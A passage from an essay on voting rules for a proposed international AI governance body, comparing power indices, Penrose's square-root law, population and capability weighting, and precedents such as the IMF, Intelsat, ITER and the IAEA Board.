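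The British geneticist Lionel Penrose devised this measure of power in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. Penrose's measure divides a member's swings by the number of ways the other members can vote. In the example there are sixteen ways, so a large member scores 8/16, or 0.5, and the smallest scores 2/16, or 0.125. The Banzhaf index, which the table gives as percentages, divides a member's swings by the total for all members. Felsenthal and Machover warn that the index only compares members under a single rule. If a new rule makes decisions much harder to pass, every member can lose power while the percentages stay the same.

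Penrose also distinguished influence from luck. If everyone votes at random, a member whose vote never changes the outcome is still on the winning side half the time. The member with 3 votes is on the winning side 56% of the time, only six percentage points more often than if it had no vote, though its government may find 56% respectable.

Some economists prefer another measure, the Shapley–Shubik index, which treats a vote as a contest for a prize that the winners share. In the example it gives 32%, 32%, 23%, 7% and 7%, almost the same as Banzhaf's index. Felsenthal and Machover think Banzhaf's index measures a member's influence over what a body decides, while Shapley–Shubik measures its share of the prize. Influence, which Penrose also wanted to measure, is the right thing to measure for a limit on training runs, since a limit applies to everybody whether or not they voted for it. Shapley–Shubik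 fits better when members divide a fixed stock of computing power.

*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* tested whether these counts describe how people with unequal votes behave. Its subjects held blocks of votes and traded support in supervised online chat rooms. Two standard indices matched the power that the subjects turned out to have, while simple proportionality to votes did not. The experiment deliberately removed most other political forces, so its results support the arithmetic but provide little evidence about an assembly in which one member makes the chips that the others need.

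### Penrose's square-root law

Penrose was more interested in citizens than in governments. A citizen's influence on a world assembly depends on her influence over how her government votes and on her government's influence in the assembly. Citizens everywhere have equal influence only if the product of the two is the same in every country.

When a country with an odd number of voters, N, votes on a question with two answers, one voter decides the result only if the others split evenly. If each of the others votes as if by tossing a fair coin, the probability of an even split is the number of ways to choose half of the N − 1 other voters, divided by 2 to the power N − 1. With five voters, the other four can vote in sixteen ways, six of which are even splits, so the probability is 37.5%.

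For large numbers, Stirling's formula, a standard approximation for long products, simplifies the calculation. If there are 2k other voters, the probability of an even split is about 1/√(πk). Since k is roughly half of N,

probability of being decisive ≈ √(2/(πN)).

A voter's chance of being decisive is about 1 in 1,250 in a country with a million voters and about 1 in 2,500 in a country with four million. The second country is four times as large, but its voters have half the chance of being decisive, so its delegate needs only twice as much power in the assembly to make up for it. A delegate's power should therefore grow with √N, where N is the number of voters. *Physics for fairer voting* (Życzkowski, Slomczyński and Zastawniak, 2006) explains that this cancels out the 1/√N in the citizen's chance at home. Penrose concluded that a nation of 400 million should have ten times as many votes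 in an international assembly as a nation of 4 million, although it has a hundred times as many people.

Votes in proportion to population would give citizens of large countries too much influence. A large country votes as a bloc even when its people are almost evenly divided, so its government casts votes on behalf of millions of people who disagree with it.

Applied to the UN's 193 members, with the 2025 projections, the law gives these shares of the votes:

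| | By population | By square root | One state, one vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| China | 17.2% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| United States | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Nigeria | 2.9% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Germany | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Norway | 0.07% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Tuvalu | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.5% |
| The 128 smallest states together | 8% | 31% | 66% |

The square-root rule would give every country except the sixteen most populous a larger share of the votes than they would have under votes by population. Compared with equal votes, it would give about 70 states a larger share and more than 120 a smaller one.

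The law concerns voting power, and square-root votes produce square-root power only if there are enough members and the quota is suitable. The match is poor in the five-member example, where the three smaller members have the same number of swings although their populations range from 3 to 10. *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers* (Machover, 2007) puts the minimum at around fifteen members. The best quota depends on how unequal the members are. For the EU's 27 members at the time it was 61.6% of the votes, and the same formula gives about 55% for the UN's 193. Machover, who supports the law, thinks its advocates should be flexible about the quota. A low quota makes the assembly less likely to go against a majority of the people, while a high one protects existing arrangements and gives each state more power to block.

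Penrose meant the rule for the UN General Assembly. Machover says Penrose hoped, as many people did in 1946, that the UN would develop into a kind of federal world government, and that the idea fell into obscurity when the Cold War ended that hope. Academics later revived it for the EU. Poland argued for it almost alone at a summit in 2007, and the governments chose a rule much further from Penrose's than the one they already had. Machover saw little reason for optimism. The EU's members trust one another more than the UN's do, so a world body would probably find the rule even harder to adopt.

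### Do people vote like tossed coins?

The coin-toss assumption matters, even though nobody takes it literally, because it predicts very close votes in large countries. With 100 million voters, the result would typically fall within a few thousandths of a percentage point of 50%, and a 51–49 result would be practically impossible.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, checked the prediction against real elections. Using each state's results in US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, they measured how the winning margin, as a proportion of the vote, changed with the number of voters. Under the coin-toss model, the margin should shrink with the square root of the number of voters, so a state with 100 times as many voters should have a tenth of the margin. The best-fitting curve had an exponent of −0.16 instead of −0.5, so the larger state's margin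 would be about half the smaller state's. State legislatures, both houses of Congress and national elections in Europe showed similarly weak effects.

Their explanation is that voters' opinions shift together. A recession or a scandal changes opinion across a whole state or country, and adding more voters doesn't average out the change. They tested this by removing the national swing from the presidential results and randomly assigning congressional districts to imaginary states. The exponent was then −0.494, almost exactly what the coin-toss model predicts.

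If election margins barely depend on the number of voters, a voter's chance of being decisive is almost inversely proportional to that number, so a fair system would give delegates power almost in proportion to population. Gelman and colleagues found that their data supported a rule based on population to the power 0.9, though they hesitated to recommend such an inelegant rule. Under it, Penrose's nation of 400 million would have about 63 times as many votes as his nation of 4 million, compared with 10 times under the square-root law and 100 times under strict proportionality.

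Felsenthal and Machover had already answered the charge that such measures are unrealistic by arguing that the measures have a normative purpose. In their view, a constitution has to last for decades, through issues and alliances nobody can foresee, so the people who write it should ignore what they know about present opinions and treat every pattern of votes as equally likely. They compare equal voting power with equality before the law, which doesn't promise that everyone will do equally well in court.

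This is a good reason to ignore which countries are currently on friendly terms, but it doesn't justify modelling votes as coin tosses. As Gelman and colleagues point out, treating all voters equally is different from treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. A model can give every voter the same standing and still allow for people in the same country influencing one another. Founders can expect Nigerians to have more in common with each other than with Norwegians, even without knowing how Nigerians will vote on AI in 2040.

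Later theory mostly suggests that the right voting weights depend on how far opinion divides along national lines. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, dropped the assumption that every question has only two answers. In their model, each voter has a preferred point on a scale, such as the permitted size of a training run. Each delegate adopts the view of the country's median voter, the one with equal numbers on either side, and the assembly settles on the weighted median of the delegates. If voters are independent, the median of a large country usually lies close to the middle of world opinion because it averages over more people. The assembly therefore settles on that country's position more often, and square-root votes are enough to give citizens equal influence. If opinion instead shifts country by country, that advantage largely disappears and votes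 should be proportional to population. Kurz and colleagues call the square-root result "fragile" because even modest divisions along national lines overturn it. *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016) likewise says that Penrose's square-root rule "lacks robustness".

The answer also depends on what founders want to equalise or minimise. In *Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters*, Kirsch and Toth (2021) looked for the weights that bring an assembly's votes closest to a referendum of everybody, when voters influence one another both within countries and across borders. When this influence is weak, the best rule gives every country the same fixed number of votes plus an amount that grows with the square root of its population. This seems to support combining equal votes for states with votes based on population. But when the influence is strong and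 pushes everyone towards the same vote, any weights do equally well, because nearly all the countries vote the same way. *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure* (2025) covers how to estimate the strength of such influence and the weights that would follow. No one can yet use this to set votes for a world assembly on AI, because there has never been a global referendum from which to measure voters' influence on one another.

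Opinion on AI seems likely to divide along national lines. People in one country share media, schools and a labour market, and may work for the same AI industry or resent the same foreign one. If so, giving citizens equal influence requires allocating votes closer to in proportion to population than to its square root. The elections that Gelman and colleagues studied were all American or European, so applying their findings worldwide is an inference, but I would need strong evidence from elsewhere to prefer the coin-toss model. Founders may still choose square roots as a compromise between large and small states, but they should then defend the choice as a compromise rather than claim that it makes every person equal.

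The case for square roots is even weaker in a parliamentary assembly. Penrose's argument depends on each country casting all its votes the same way. If delegates vote individually and reflect the divisions among their voters, a country split 51–49 sends delegates split about 51–49, and seats in proportion to population give people roughly equal influence. Degressive allocation, which gives smaller countries more seats per person, therefore gives their people extra weight in a UN parliamentary assembly. Supporters can justify this only by the equality of states or the need to get small states to agree.

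### India and China

One objection to making votes strictly proportional to population is that two governments would have 35% of the votes. Under a two-thirds rule, they could together block a proposal that all 191 other members supported. Under a simple majority, the seven most populous states could pass a proposal against all the rest.

India and China's large share of the votes is less alarming than it sounds. The two countries often disagree, and when they do, their votes would nearly cancel out and the other countries would decide the outcome. India's absence from WAICO suggests that they could disagree about AI too. Each government would also represent more than 1.4 billion people, so anyone who objects to India having more votes than all of Europe has to explain why an Indian should count for less than a European.

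The worry is more serious when India and China agree. They could jointly refuse inspections, for example, and no coalition could overrule them. A cap on any member's share would prevent this. With a limit of 10% each, the two could hold at most 20% of the votes and would need allies to block a two-thirds majority. The campaign's degressive models achieve much the same result by a different method. Both approaches give people in the two largest countries less weight than people elsewhere, giving up part of the principle of proportional votes to make the institution safer for its other members.

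With votes in proportion to population, the United States would have 4.2% of the total, eight times its share under one state, one vote. But China, its only rival at the frontier of AI, would have four times as many votes as the United States, and an American government comparing voting rules would probably consider China's share before its own. Votes in proportion to the square root of population would narrow China's advantage to two to one, and some proposals mix population with GDP, which would narrow it further.

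The UN projects that Africa's share of the world's population will rise from about 19% in 2025 to about a quarter in 2050, while China's population falls. Tying votes to current population would give African governments a larger share of them without a new negotiation, whereas fixed weights or permanent seats would have to be renegotiated.

### Governments that nobody elected

Allocating votes by population relies on the assumption that a government speaks for its people. Penrose's calculation starts with a citizen's chance of changing their delegate's vote. Where citizens can't remove their government, that chance is practically zero, so giving the country more votes gives them practically no more influence. China's leadership would control the country's 17.2% of the votes. Equal votes also empower unelected governments, as critics of WAICO point out, but each government gets only one vote,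 which isn't meant to reflect how many people it represents.

Defenders can reply that representation has never depended entirely on the right to vote. Gelman and colleagues note that electoral systems normally count whole populations, including children and non-citizens who can't vote, because officials represent them too. On this view, China's weight reflects the number of people there whom AI rules will affect, and excluding them would punish them for having no elections. I find this only partly convincing. Children live with adults who can vote and usually care about them, but in an authoritarian state no one can vote the leadership out.

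Founders could give population votes only to elected governments, but someone would then have to decide which elections were genuine, and states would fight over borderline cases. Worse, the rule would give China, one of the two frontier states, a strong reason to stay out. A treaty that limited training runs everywhere except China would fail at its main purpose, and other states would be less willing to accept limits.

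Direct elections to a parliamentary assembly would help only where governments allowed them to be free. Elsewhere the ruling party would choose the delegates, who would probably vote together even if the rules required them to vote individually. Under strict proportionality, a populous country of this kind would gain influence both from its number of delegates and from their voting together, while delegates from a democracy of the same size would split their votes.

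A lottery avoids this because no government picks the members. About 18 people in an assembly of 105 would come from China, and they could disagree with the Chinese government and with one another. The organisers would still need access to China to find them. Members from authoritarian states would also have to go home afterwards, so they would need secret ballots and probably anonymity to say what they thought.

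## Votes in proportion to contribution or AI capability

The United States has roughly three-quarters of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, but it would have less than 5% of the votes in a world AI body if votes were equal or based on population. An American negotiator would probably ask why governments with no AI industry should decide what American companies may build, or how to spend American money.

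People who want to weight votes by contribution or AI capability argue that doing so is fair. They think a government's say in a project should match how much it pays for it. They also think a government whose companies own AI chips shouldn't lose control of them to a majority of governments without chips, and that governments without training runs shouldn't be able to order another government to stop its own.

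The case for giving larger contributors more votes depends on the size of the budget. Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, reviewed the budgets of 20 international organisations and estimated what an AI equivalent would cost. Scientific assessment came to between $5 million and $50 million a year, and joint research to between $1 billion and $10 billion. No member would pay much for scientific assessment, so the largest contributor would have a weak claim to extra votes. Even an expensive project can separate votes from payments, as CERN does by giving each member one vote whatever it pays. Curl suggests that an AI body might do the same to give developing countries more say.

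Weighted voting is fairly unusual. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), about 20% of international organisations used it after the Second World War. It became common in development banks and single-commodity trade organisations, which had narrow tasks and an obvious measure for weighting votes, such as exports. An AI body would have broader tasks and no obvious measure.

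### The IMF: votes by economic size

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble, mostly with money from its members. Each member has a quota, a sum that determines how much it pays in, how much it can borrow and most of its votes.

A formula estimates what each quota should be. According to the IMF, it takes a weighted average of a country's GDP (50%), openness to the world economy (30%), economic variability (15%) and international reserves (5%). GDP is itself a blend, 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for differences in prices. The formula then raises the result to the power of 0.95:

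calculated share ∝ (0.5 × GDP + 0.3 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

The exponent slightly reduces the gap between large and small members. A country that scores 100 times as high as another gets about 79 times the share.

The IMF's formula only guides negotiations over quotas, and the quotas that governments agree on can be very different from its results. In *A Challenging Imperative*, Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques (2025) calculate that if the IMF applied the formula strictly, the United States' share of the votes would fall from 16.5% to 13.99%, and China's would rise from 6.08% to 13.84%.

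Every IMF member also gets the same number of basic votes. These make up 5.5% of all votes, down from 11% when the IMF began, according to Boston University's *The IMF’s 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*. Each of the about 190 members gets roughly 0.03% of all votes this way, which is nearly all the voting power of a country as small as Tuvalu.

Changing the quotas or amending the IMF's founding agreement requires 85% of the votes. The United States has 16.5%, which leaves the other members with 83.5%, so no decision that needs 85% can pass without American support. This is a hidden veto, like B's in the invented example. No other country has one alone, but the European members do if they vote together.

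The United States would lose its veto if its share of the votes fell to 15%. Boston University calculates that basic votes could rise to 14.3% of the total before this happened. The United States has about 17.4% of the votes that come from quotas. If quota votes made up only 85.7% of the total, it would have 14.9% of all votes from its quota and a little under 0.1% from basic votes, or almost exactly 15% altogether.

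A high threshold also has a drawback for the member with the veto. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) cites earlier work by the economist Dennis Leech, who found that American voting power in the IMF is much greater than the American share of votes but falls steeply as the threshold rises. At 85%, many small groups of members can also block a proposal, so the United States can stop almost any important proposal but needs nearly everyone's support to pass one.

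### Intelsat: votes by use

Intelsat, which built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, gave the most votes to the countries expected to use it most. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded it in 1964. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the founders used estimates from international telephone calls because there was no satellite traffic to count yet. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which increased the American share by including calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

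The United States began with about 61% of the votes. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17% between them, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion to make room. Since 83% of 61% is 50.6%, the United States would keep its majority however many countries joined. (Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1% and the minimum as 50.5%, but 83% of 60.1% is slightly less than half, so the first figure is probably a slip.)

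With this majority the United States could block any decision, but for the fourteen most important types it also needed the agreement of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to be in favour. If the members still disagreed after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5% for decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches, and the United States could then go ahead without Europe. The members made most decisions unanimously, but the Europeans negotiated knowing that they could delay decisions in those four areas by only two months.

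The 1964 agreements were temporary. The permanent ones, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40% regardless of use. A major proposal could pass the new board with two-thirds of the votes or with the support of all but three of the governors, so the United States couldn't block one alone.

Forethought argues that the United States gave up later influence over Intelsat because it cared most about early choices, especially the type of satellite. A similar trade might work for a joint AI project, although Forethought notes that the United States would have less reason to make it if its lead were likely to grow. Intelsat is weaker evidence for a body that sets limits, because its members were running a service they all wanted. The main restriction on them was a ban on separate regional satellite systems, which suited the United States so well that it tried to keep it in the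 permanent agreements.

### ITER: votes by contribution, with unanimity for the main decisions

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor that the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building together in France. Forethought's overview of voting structures gives the EU 45.6% of the votes and each of the other six 9.1%, in line with their contributions. (Forethought calls the overview a rough note and says that much of it comes from conversations with language models, so the details deserve some caution.)

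The weights can produce extremely unequal voting power, even though they look moderate. If a simple majority decided, the EU could win with any one partner, while the other six could defeat it only by all voting together. The EU's vote would decide the outcome in 62 of the 64 ways the other six could vote. Each other member's vote would decide it in only two of the 64 ways the remaining members could vote.

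ITER avoids this on the questions its members care about most. They must be unanimous to set the budget, change how they share costs, choose the director-general, admit a member or amend the agreement. The United States and China each have a fifth as many votes as the EU, but either can block any of these decisions.

Both frontier states have accepted a small vote weight in ITER, a technology project where they kept a veto over money and membership. But ITER has only seven members, and unanimity among 193 states would be far harder to reach. It also doesn't regulate the fusion research that its members do at home, so none of them risked having to stop a national programme by joining.

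### Three proposals for AI

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, would give votes to companies as well as governments. SCSP's *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)* describes a body that grows out of the G20. It would add generative-AI developers above a certain level of computing power and any state that is home to one, such as the United Arab Emirates. Governments would have twice as many votes in total as the companies. Each government's votes would be proportional to the number of qualifying companies in its jurisdiction, with a minimum of one vote.

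SCSP doesn't give the computing threshold, the majority needed for a decision or how companies would divide their third of the votes. To see how the rule might work, suppose 20 companies qualify and have equal votes: ten American, six Chinese and one each from France, Canada, South Korea and the UAE. The government members are the 19 countries in the G20 plus the UAE, leaving aside the EU and the African Union.

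| Members | Share of all votes |
|---|---|
| US government | 19.6% |
| Ten American companies | 16.7% |
| Chinese government | 11.8% |
| Six Chinese companies | 10.0% |
| 18 other governments | 35.3% |
| Four other companies | 6.7% |

No one would have a majority or a veto alone. The US government and American companies would together have 36% of the votes, enough to block a decision that needs two-thirds if they all voted together. Each new American company would add to both the government's votes and the companies' votes, so the system counts a country's AI industry twice. Being outvoted would affect members fairly little, because the forum would write standards for national regulators to adopt and rely on peer review and market pressure to encourage adoption.

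A much more ambitious proposal is for countries to jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, countries' votes would depend on their ownership shares in the project. The United States would have 52%, and eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea) would share 15%. Countries that refrain from unauthorised frontier training and from attacks on members would share another 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population. Later members, possibly including China, could buy the remaining 23%.

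Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could veto these too, since no one could reach two-thirds of the votes without it. Together with all eight other founders, it would have 67%, just enough to pass a major decision without any other country. China couldn't block a major decision alone even if it bought the whole 23%.

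A gap in the plan could give the United States even more power. Companies may buy some of the 23%, but their shares carry no votes. If companies bought all of it and those shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to reach two-thirds alone. The only remaining check would be the requirement that the founders agree, which the plan's accompanying draft treaty omits.

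Forethought accepts that this would be unjust to most of the world's population but doubts that the United States would agree to less influence. Its plan adds two safeguards to the voting rule to restrain the largest member. Each founder could shut down the project's data centres, and the founders would divide the encrypted model weights among themselves so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders. These safeguards would probably matter more than the voting rule if the United States tried to take over the project.

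The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, Guerreschi's campaign for a constituent assembly on AI, would at first weight votes mainly by population and GDP. GDP's weight would fall to zero as member states brought literacy and internet access to nearly all their citizens. Voters would elect 20% of the delegates directly, and a lottery would choose another 5%. Early members would get temporary extra votes. The United States and China could join at any time, but neither could take part until the other had joined.

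The campaign doesn't say how it would combine population and GDP. If each counted for half, with GDP at market exchange rates, China would have about 17% of the votes, the United States 15% and India 11%. Even together, the United States and China would have just under the third of the votes needed to block a two-thirds decision. With GDP at purchasing-power parity, the American share would be only about 10%. The American share would then fall to 4.2% as GDP lost its influence, so the United States would be joining a body whose rules guaranteed that it would lose most of its votes.

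*Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* defends initially weighting votes by GDP by pointing to the differences in power between states and to the three billion people who are illiterate or offline. But this weighting gives those people's governments less influence when they most need investment. Rich members would also have a reason to delay paying for schools and internet connections, because they would lose votes as more people became literate and got online.

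### What could a body measure?

All these proposals depend on a measure that members trust. If votes followed the UN panel's figures for computing power exactly, the United States could pass any two-thirds decision alone. Founders could instead borrow Intelsat's 40% cap and divide the other 60% of votes among the remaining countries in proportion to their computing power. China, with 15% of the computing power, would then have 36% of the votes, and China and the United States could each veto a two-thirds decision. The cap would change the balance of power far more than any improvement in the data.

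| Measure | Who would gain most | How quickly shares could change | How states could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed computing power | United States, then China | Within a year, as data centres open | Count idle or outdated chips |
| Large training runs | United States and China | With each new run | Start runs to earn votes, or split one into several |
| National spending on AI | Rich states | Each budget year | Relabel other technology spending |
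| Payments to the body | Rich states, even those with no AI industry | Whenever a member pays more | Buy votes openly |
| Number of users | Populous states with good internet access | Within months | Create duplicate or automated accounts |

Installed computing power is probably the best measure of which countries would have to restrain themselves, but their shares can change quickly. If China doubled its computing power in a year while nobody else added any, its share would rise from 15% to 26%. The body's founders would also have to decide whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf counts towards the host country's share or that of the United States.

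The UN's maritime organisation had a similar dispute over its safety committee, on which its convention reserved places for the "largest ship-owning nations". Liberia and Panama had huge registered fleets, mostly because foreign owners registered their ships there, and other members refused to elect them. In 1960 the International Court of Justice decided that registration determined which nations qualified, so the committee's membership broke the rules. A treaty that awarded votes for "national computing power" without defining it would invite the same argument.

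Training runs are hard to count because developers can keep them secret. Basing votes only on runs and chips that the body's inspectors had verified could encourage openness, because a state would have to admit inspectors to have all its runs and chips counted. But a country might train unneeded models to gain votes, and one that agreed to pause training would lose votes.

Founders could use the number of users to measure who depends on AI, but not who makes it. Allocating votes by use worked for Intelsat because telephone companies already recorded traffic to bill one another. AI companies hold the equivalent records privately. Users are also hard to count, because one person may use several services and one company may run thousands of automated agents. Counting people would give a result close to votes by population, while counting computation would favour rich countries and companies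 that use AI heavily.

Payments to the body are the easiest contributions to verify, since its own accounts show them, but basing votes on them could let a rich government buy influence over AI without having any stake in its development. In September 2026, finance ministers and central bankers from the BRICS group of emerging economies said that voluntary contributions shouldn't affect voting power at the IMF, according to The Pioneer's *BRICS seeks bigger say in World Bank, IMF, slams unilateral tariffs* (2026).

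Curl describes basing members' contributions on a measure that fits the organisation's purpose. The World Trade Organization charges members according to their trade, and a joint research body could charge each country according to how many of its researchers work there. Under that rule, Italy would pay more than Germany at CERN, because it supplies 16.1% of the personnel and Germany supplies 9.3%. Curl proposes this for fees, with a cap and merit-based hiring to discourage manipulation. If the same count also determined votes, governments would have a stronger reason to push for their own citizens to be hired.

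### How slowly the IMF changes its weights

The IMF must review its quotas at least every five years, and any change requires 85% of the votes (IMF 2023). Members agreed on the current formula in 2008, and in 2010 they agreed on a reform to give emerging economies more weight, but the reform took effect only in 2016. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* attributes much of the delay to the US administration and Congress, which took five years to agree on the reform.

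The next review ended in 2020 with no increase in quotas. In December 2023, members agreed to raise quotas by 50% but kept every country's share the same. They asked for options for redistributing the shares to be ready by June 2025. The G-24's *Intergovernmental Group of Twenty-Four on International Monetary Affairs and Development* (2025), a statement of the position of a group of developing countries, notes the delay in that work and supports a new plan to agree on general principles by April 2026. The principles were agreed on time, and according to IMF (2026) they call for reforms that are "gradual" and "widely acceptable".

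Even the 2023 quota increase, which changed nobody's share, had trouble taking effect. The United States still hadn't ratified it in April 2026 (Bretton Woods Project, 2026). In May the IMF's board gave members another six months to consent, until 15 November. It also extended the period for consenting to the increases agreed in 2010 (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026).

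Colodenco and colleagues show how far voting weights have fallen behind economic size. Emerging and developing economies produce about 60% of world GDP at purchasing-power parity but have 40% of the votes. China produces over 18% of world GDP but has slightly fewer votes than Japan, which produces 3.5%. The main obstacle to updating the weights is that the members that would lose votes can block the change. As the economist Paulo Nogueira Batista puts it, "veto power is used to protect veto power". Colodenco and colleagues therefore treat their own reform proposals as feasible only if the United States and the euro area keep their vetoes and China doesn't get one.

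If an AI body needed a similar vote to change its voting weights, it would probably do worse, because computing power can shift as much in two years as GDP does in twenty. Intelsat's founders put a duty to renegotiate in the original agreement, and its permanent rules tied votes to actual use of the system. An AI treaty could follow this example by requiring the weights to be recalculated every year and to take effect without a vote.

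Regularly updating the weights would also cause problems. A frontier state that was pulling ahead would gain votes it could use to protect its lead, and one new data centre could create or remove a veto. Averaging over several years and capping each state's share would help. Updating would not benefit every developing country either. Under a strict application of the IMF formula, China would gain a great deal, but sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America would probably lose votes because their economies have grown slowly.

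### Rewarding the states that create the risk

If votes were weighted by AI capability, a country could gain influence over safety rules by building more of the systems that make those rules necessary. This would be like giving the largest emitters the most votes on climate emissions. Countries with no AI developers would have almost no say over risks they share.

Supporters argue that limits have to bind the states with the most AI capability. A majority of 150 governments can't make a training run safer if the only two countries capable of carrying it out ignore the vote, and giving those two more votes makes them more likely to accept the result. This argument has merit, but a state with enough votes to block any limit will be bound only by the limits it agrees to.

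It also justifies less power than some of the proposals give. A veto is enough to protect a government from being outvoted, while a majority also lets it impose its wishes on everyone else. ITER gives its members a veto but no majority, whereas Forethought's plan for AGI gives the United States both. Under that plan, members would need the project's approval for any outside training run above 10^27 computing operations. These approvals aren't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could use its majority to grant them to its own companies and refuse everyone else. Other members would have little reason to comply willingly, and Forethought's overview lists lower compliance among the weaknesses of weighted voting.

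The effect of a veto depends on what happens when a vote fails. Suppose the United States has 40% of the votes and decisions need two-thirds. If developers may start a large training run unless the body forbids it, the United States can block a ban on any American run. If they must wait for the body's approval, the United States can't get a run approved on its own, and any other group with more than a third of the votes can stop one. Frontier states would prefer the first rule. They might accept the second for runs far larger than any so far, because they wouldn't have to give up existing programmes.

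Founders can also weaken the incentive to build more for the sake of votes. They could base the weights on data from before the negotiations began, so that new data centres earned no extra votes, though the weights would then go out of date, as the IMF's have. SCSP would charge governments in proportion to their votes, so a larger share would cost more. But if the secretariat cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, the charge would be far too small to influence a country whose companies spend billions on chips.

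## Council seats reserved for regions

A share of the votes does little for a state that has no seat in the body that makes the decisions. The IAEA's plenary, the General Conference, holds one regular session a year. The agency's 35-member council, the Board of Governors, meets whenever it chooses and runs the agency between those sessions. The agency has about 180 members, so about 145 of them have no vote on the Board at any time.

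An AI body with 190 members would need a council mainly to save time. If every member spoke for five minutes on a proposal to limit training runs, one round would take about sixteen hours, compared with three for a council of 35. A council can also meet at short notice after a dangerous incident, and fewer people would see confidential safety plans. These advantages shrink as the council grows. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of disputes over the IAEA Board, describes an American paper from the late 1980s which warned that a Board of 44 would find consensus harder, burden its chair and cost more. Five European governments replied that a larger Board would ease the pressure on the chair and bring in more medium-sized states.

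If the plenary simply elected 35 states, any coalition with a majority could fill every seat. The Group of 77, with 133 of the UN's 193 votes, could take all 35. Reserving seats for regions prevents this and puts governments from every part of the world on the council. Founders would also only need to agree on a list of regions, which sounds easier than agreeing on a measure of AI capability.

The treaty should guarantee the regional seats in writing, because an unwritten guarantee failed at the IAEA. Some governments that negotiated the agency's statute understood that Africa and the Middle East would get two elected seats on its Board. At the first election, in 1957, the plenary chose Egypt but not Morocco. In 1961 it approved an amendment to give the area more seats, but elected no African state at the same session. The Board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to take part without a vote,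 which a few members called "second-class membership". The amendment took effect in 1963, and the area won three elected seats that year.

### The five UN regional groups

Many UN bodies divide their seats among five regional groups, which the United Nations' *Groups of Member States* describes as a way to distribute seats fairly by geography. The table counts each state in the group where it stands for election, following the United Nations' *Regional groups of Member States*, and uses UN population estimates for 2026.

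| Regional group | Member states | Population | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 1,580 million | 19% |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 4,760 million | 57% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 330 million | 4% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 670 million | 8% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 960 million | 12% |

Founders could give each group the same number of seats, or allocate seats in proportion to its number of states or its population. The results for a council of 35 are as follows, with the number of states and people per seat in brackets.

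| Regional group | Equal split | In proportion to states | In proportion to population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 7 (7.7 states, 226m people) | 10 (5.4 states, 158m) | 7 (7.7 states, 226m) |
| Asia-Pacific | 7 (7.7 states, 680m) | 10 (5.4 states, 476m) | 20 (2.7 states, 238m) |
| Eastern Europe | 7 (3.3 states, 47m) | 4 (5.8 states, 83m) | 1 (23 states, 330m) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 (4.7 states, 96m) | 6 (5.5 states, 112m) | 3 (11 states, 223m) |
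| Western Europe and others | 7 (4.1 states, 137m) | 5 (5.8 states, 192m) | 4 (7.3 states, 240m) |

An equal split gives every region the same number of seats regardless of population, much as one vote per state does for states. Each Asia-Pacific seat would represent fourteen times as many people as each Eastern European seat, and the two groups with European members, which have 52 states in total, could together block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority. Under a split by population, Asia-Pacific alone would hold a majority of the council's seats, which would defeat one of the main purposes of reserving seats for regions.

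A split by number of states avoids both problems. No group would have the twelve votes needed to block a two-thirds decision alone, and none would come close to a majority. The UN's Human Rights Council already divides its 47 seats almost exactly this way. But regional seats can also preserve an old advantage. The UN's Economic and Social Council gives the Western group 13 of its 54 seats, about five more than a split by number of states would.

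### The IAEA Board: the most advanced states, then the regions

Regional quotas alone can leave out the states a council most needs. The IAEA's founders dealt with this by reserving some seats for nuclear capability. Article VI of the IAEA statute fills the Board in three steps:

1. The outgoing Board picks ten states as the "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", a test that also counts their output of raw materials such as uranium.
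2. The statute divides the world into eight areas. If an area has none of the ten, the Board adds the most advanced member there. This currently brings the designated seats to 13.
3. The plenary elects 22 more. Latin America gets five, Western Europe and Africa four each, Eastern Europe three, the Middle East and South Asia two, and South East Asia and the Far East one each. Groups of neighbouring areas compete for the last two.

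Designated members serve for one year and elected members for two. States that hold one of the 20 seats reserved for a single region can't stand for immediate re-election. Each Board member has one vote. The budget needs a two-thirds majority, while most other decisions need a simple majority. In September 2025 the plenary elected eleven members, including Niger, Peru and the Philippines (IAEA, 2025).

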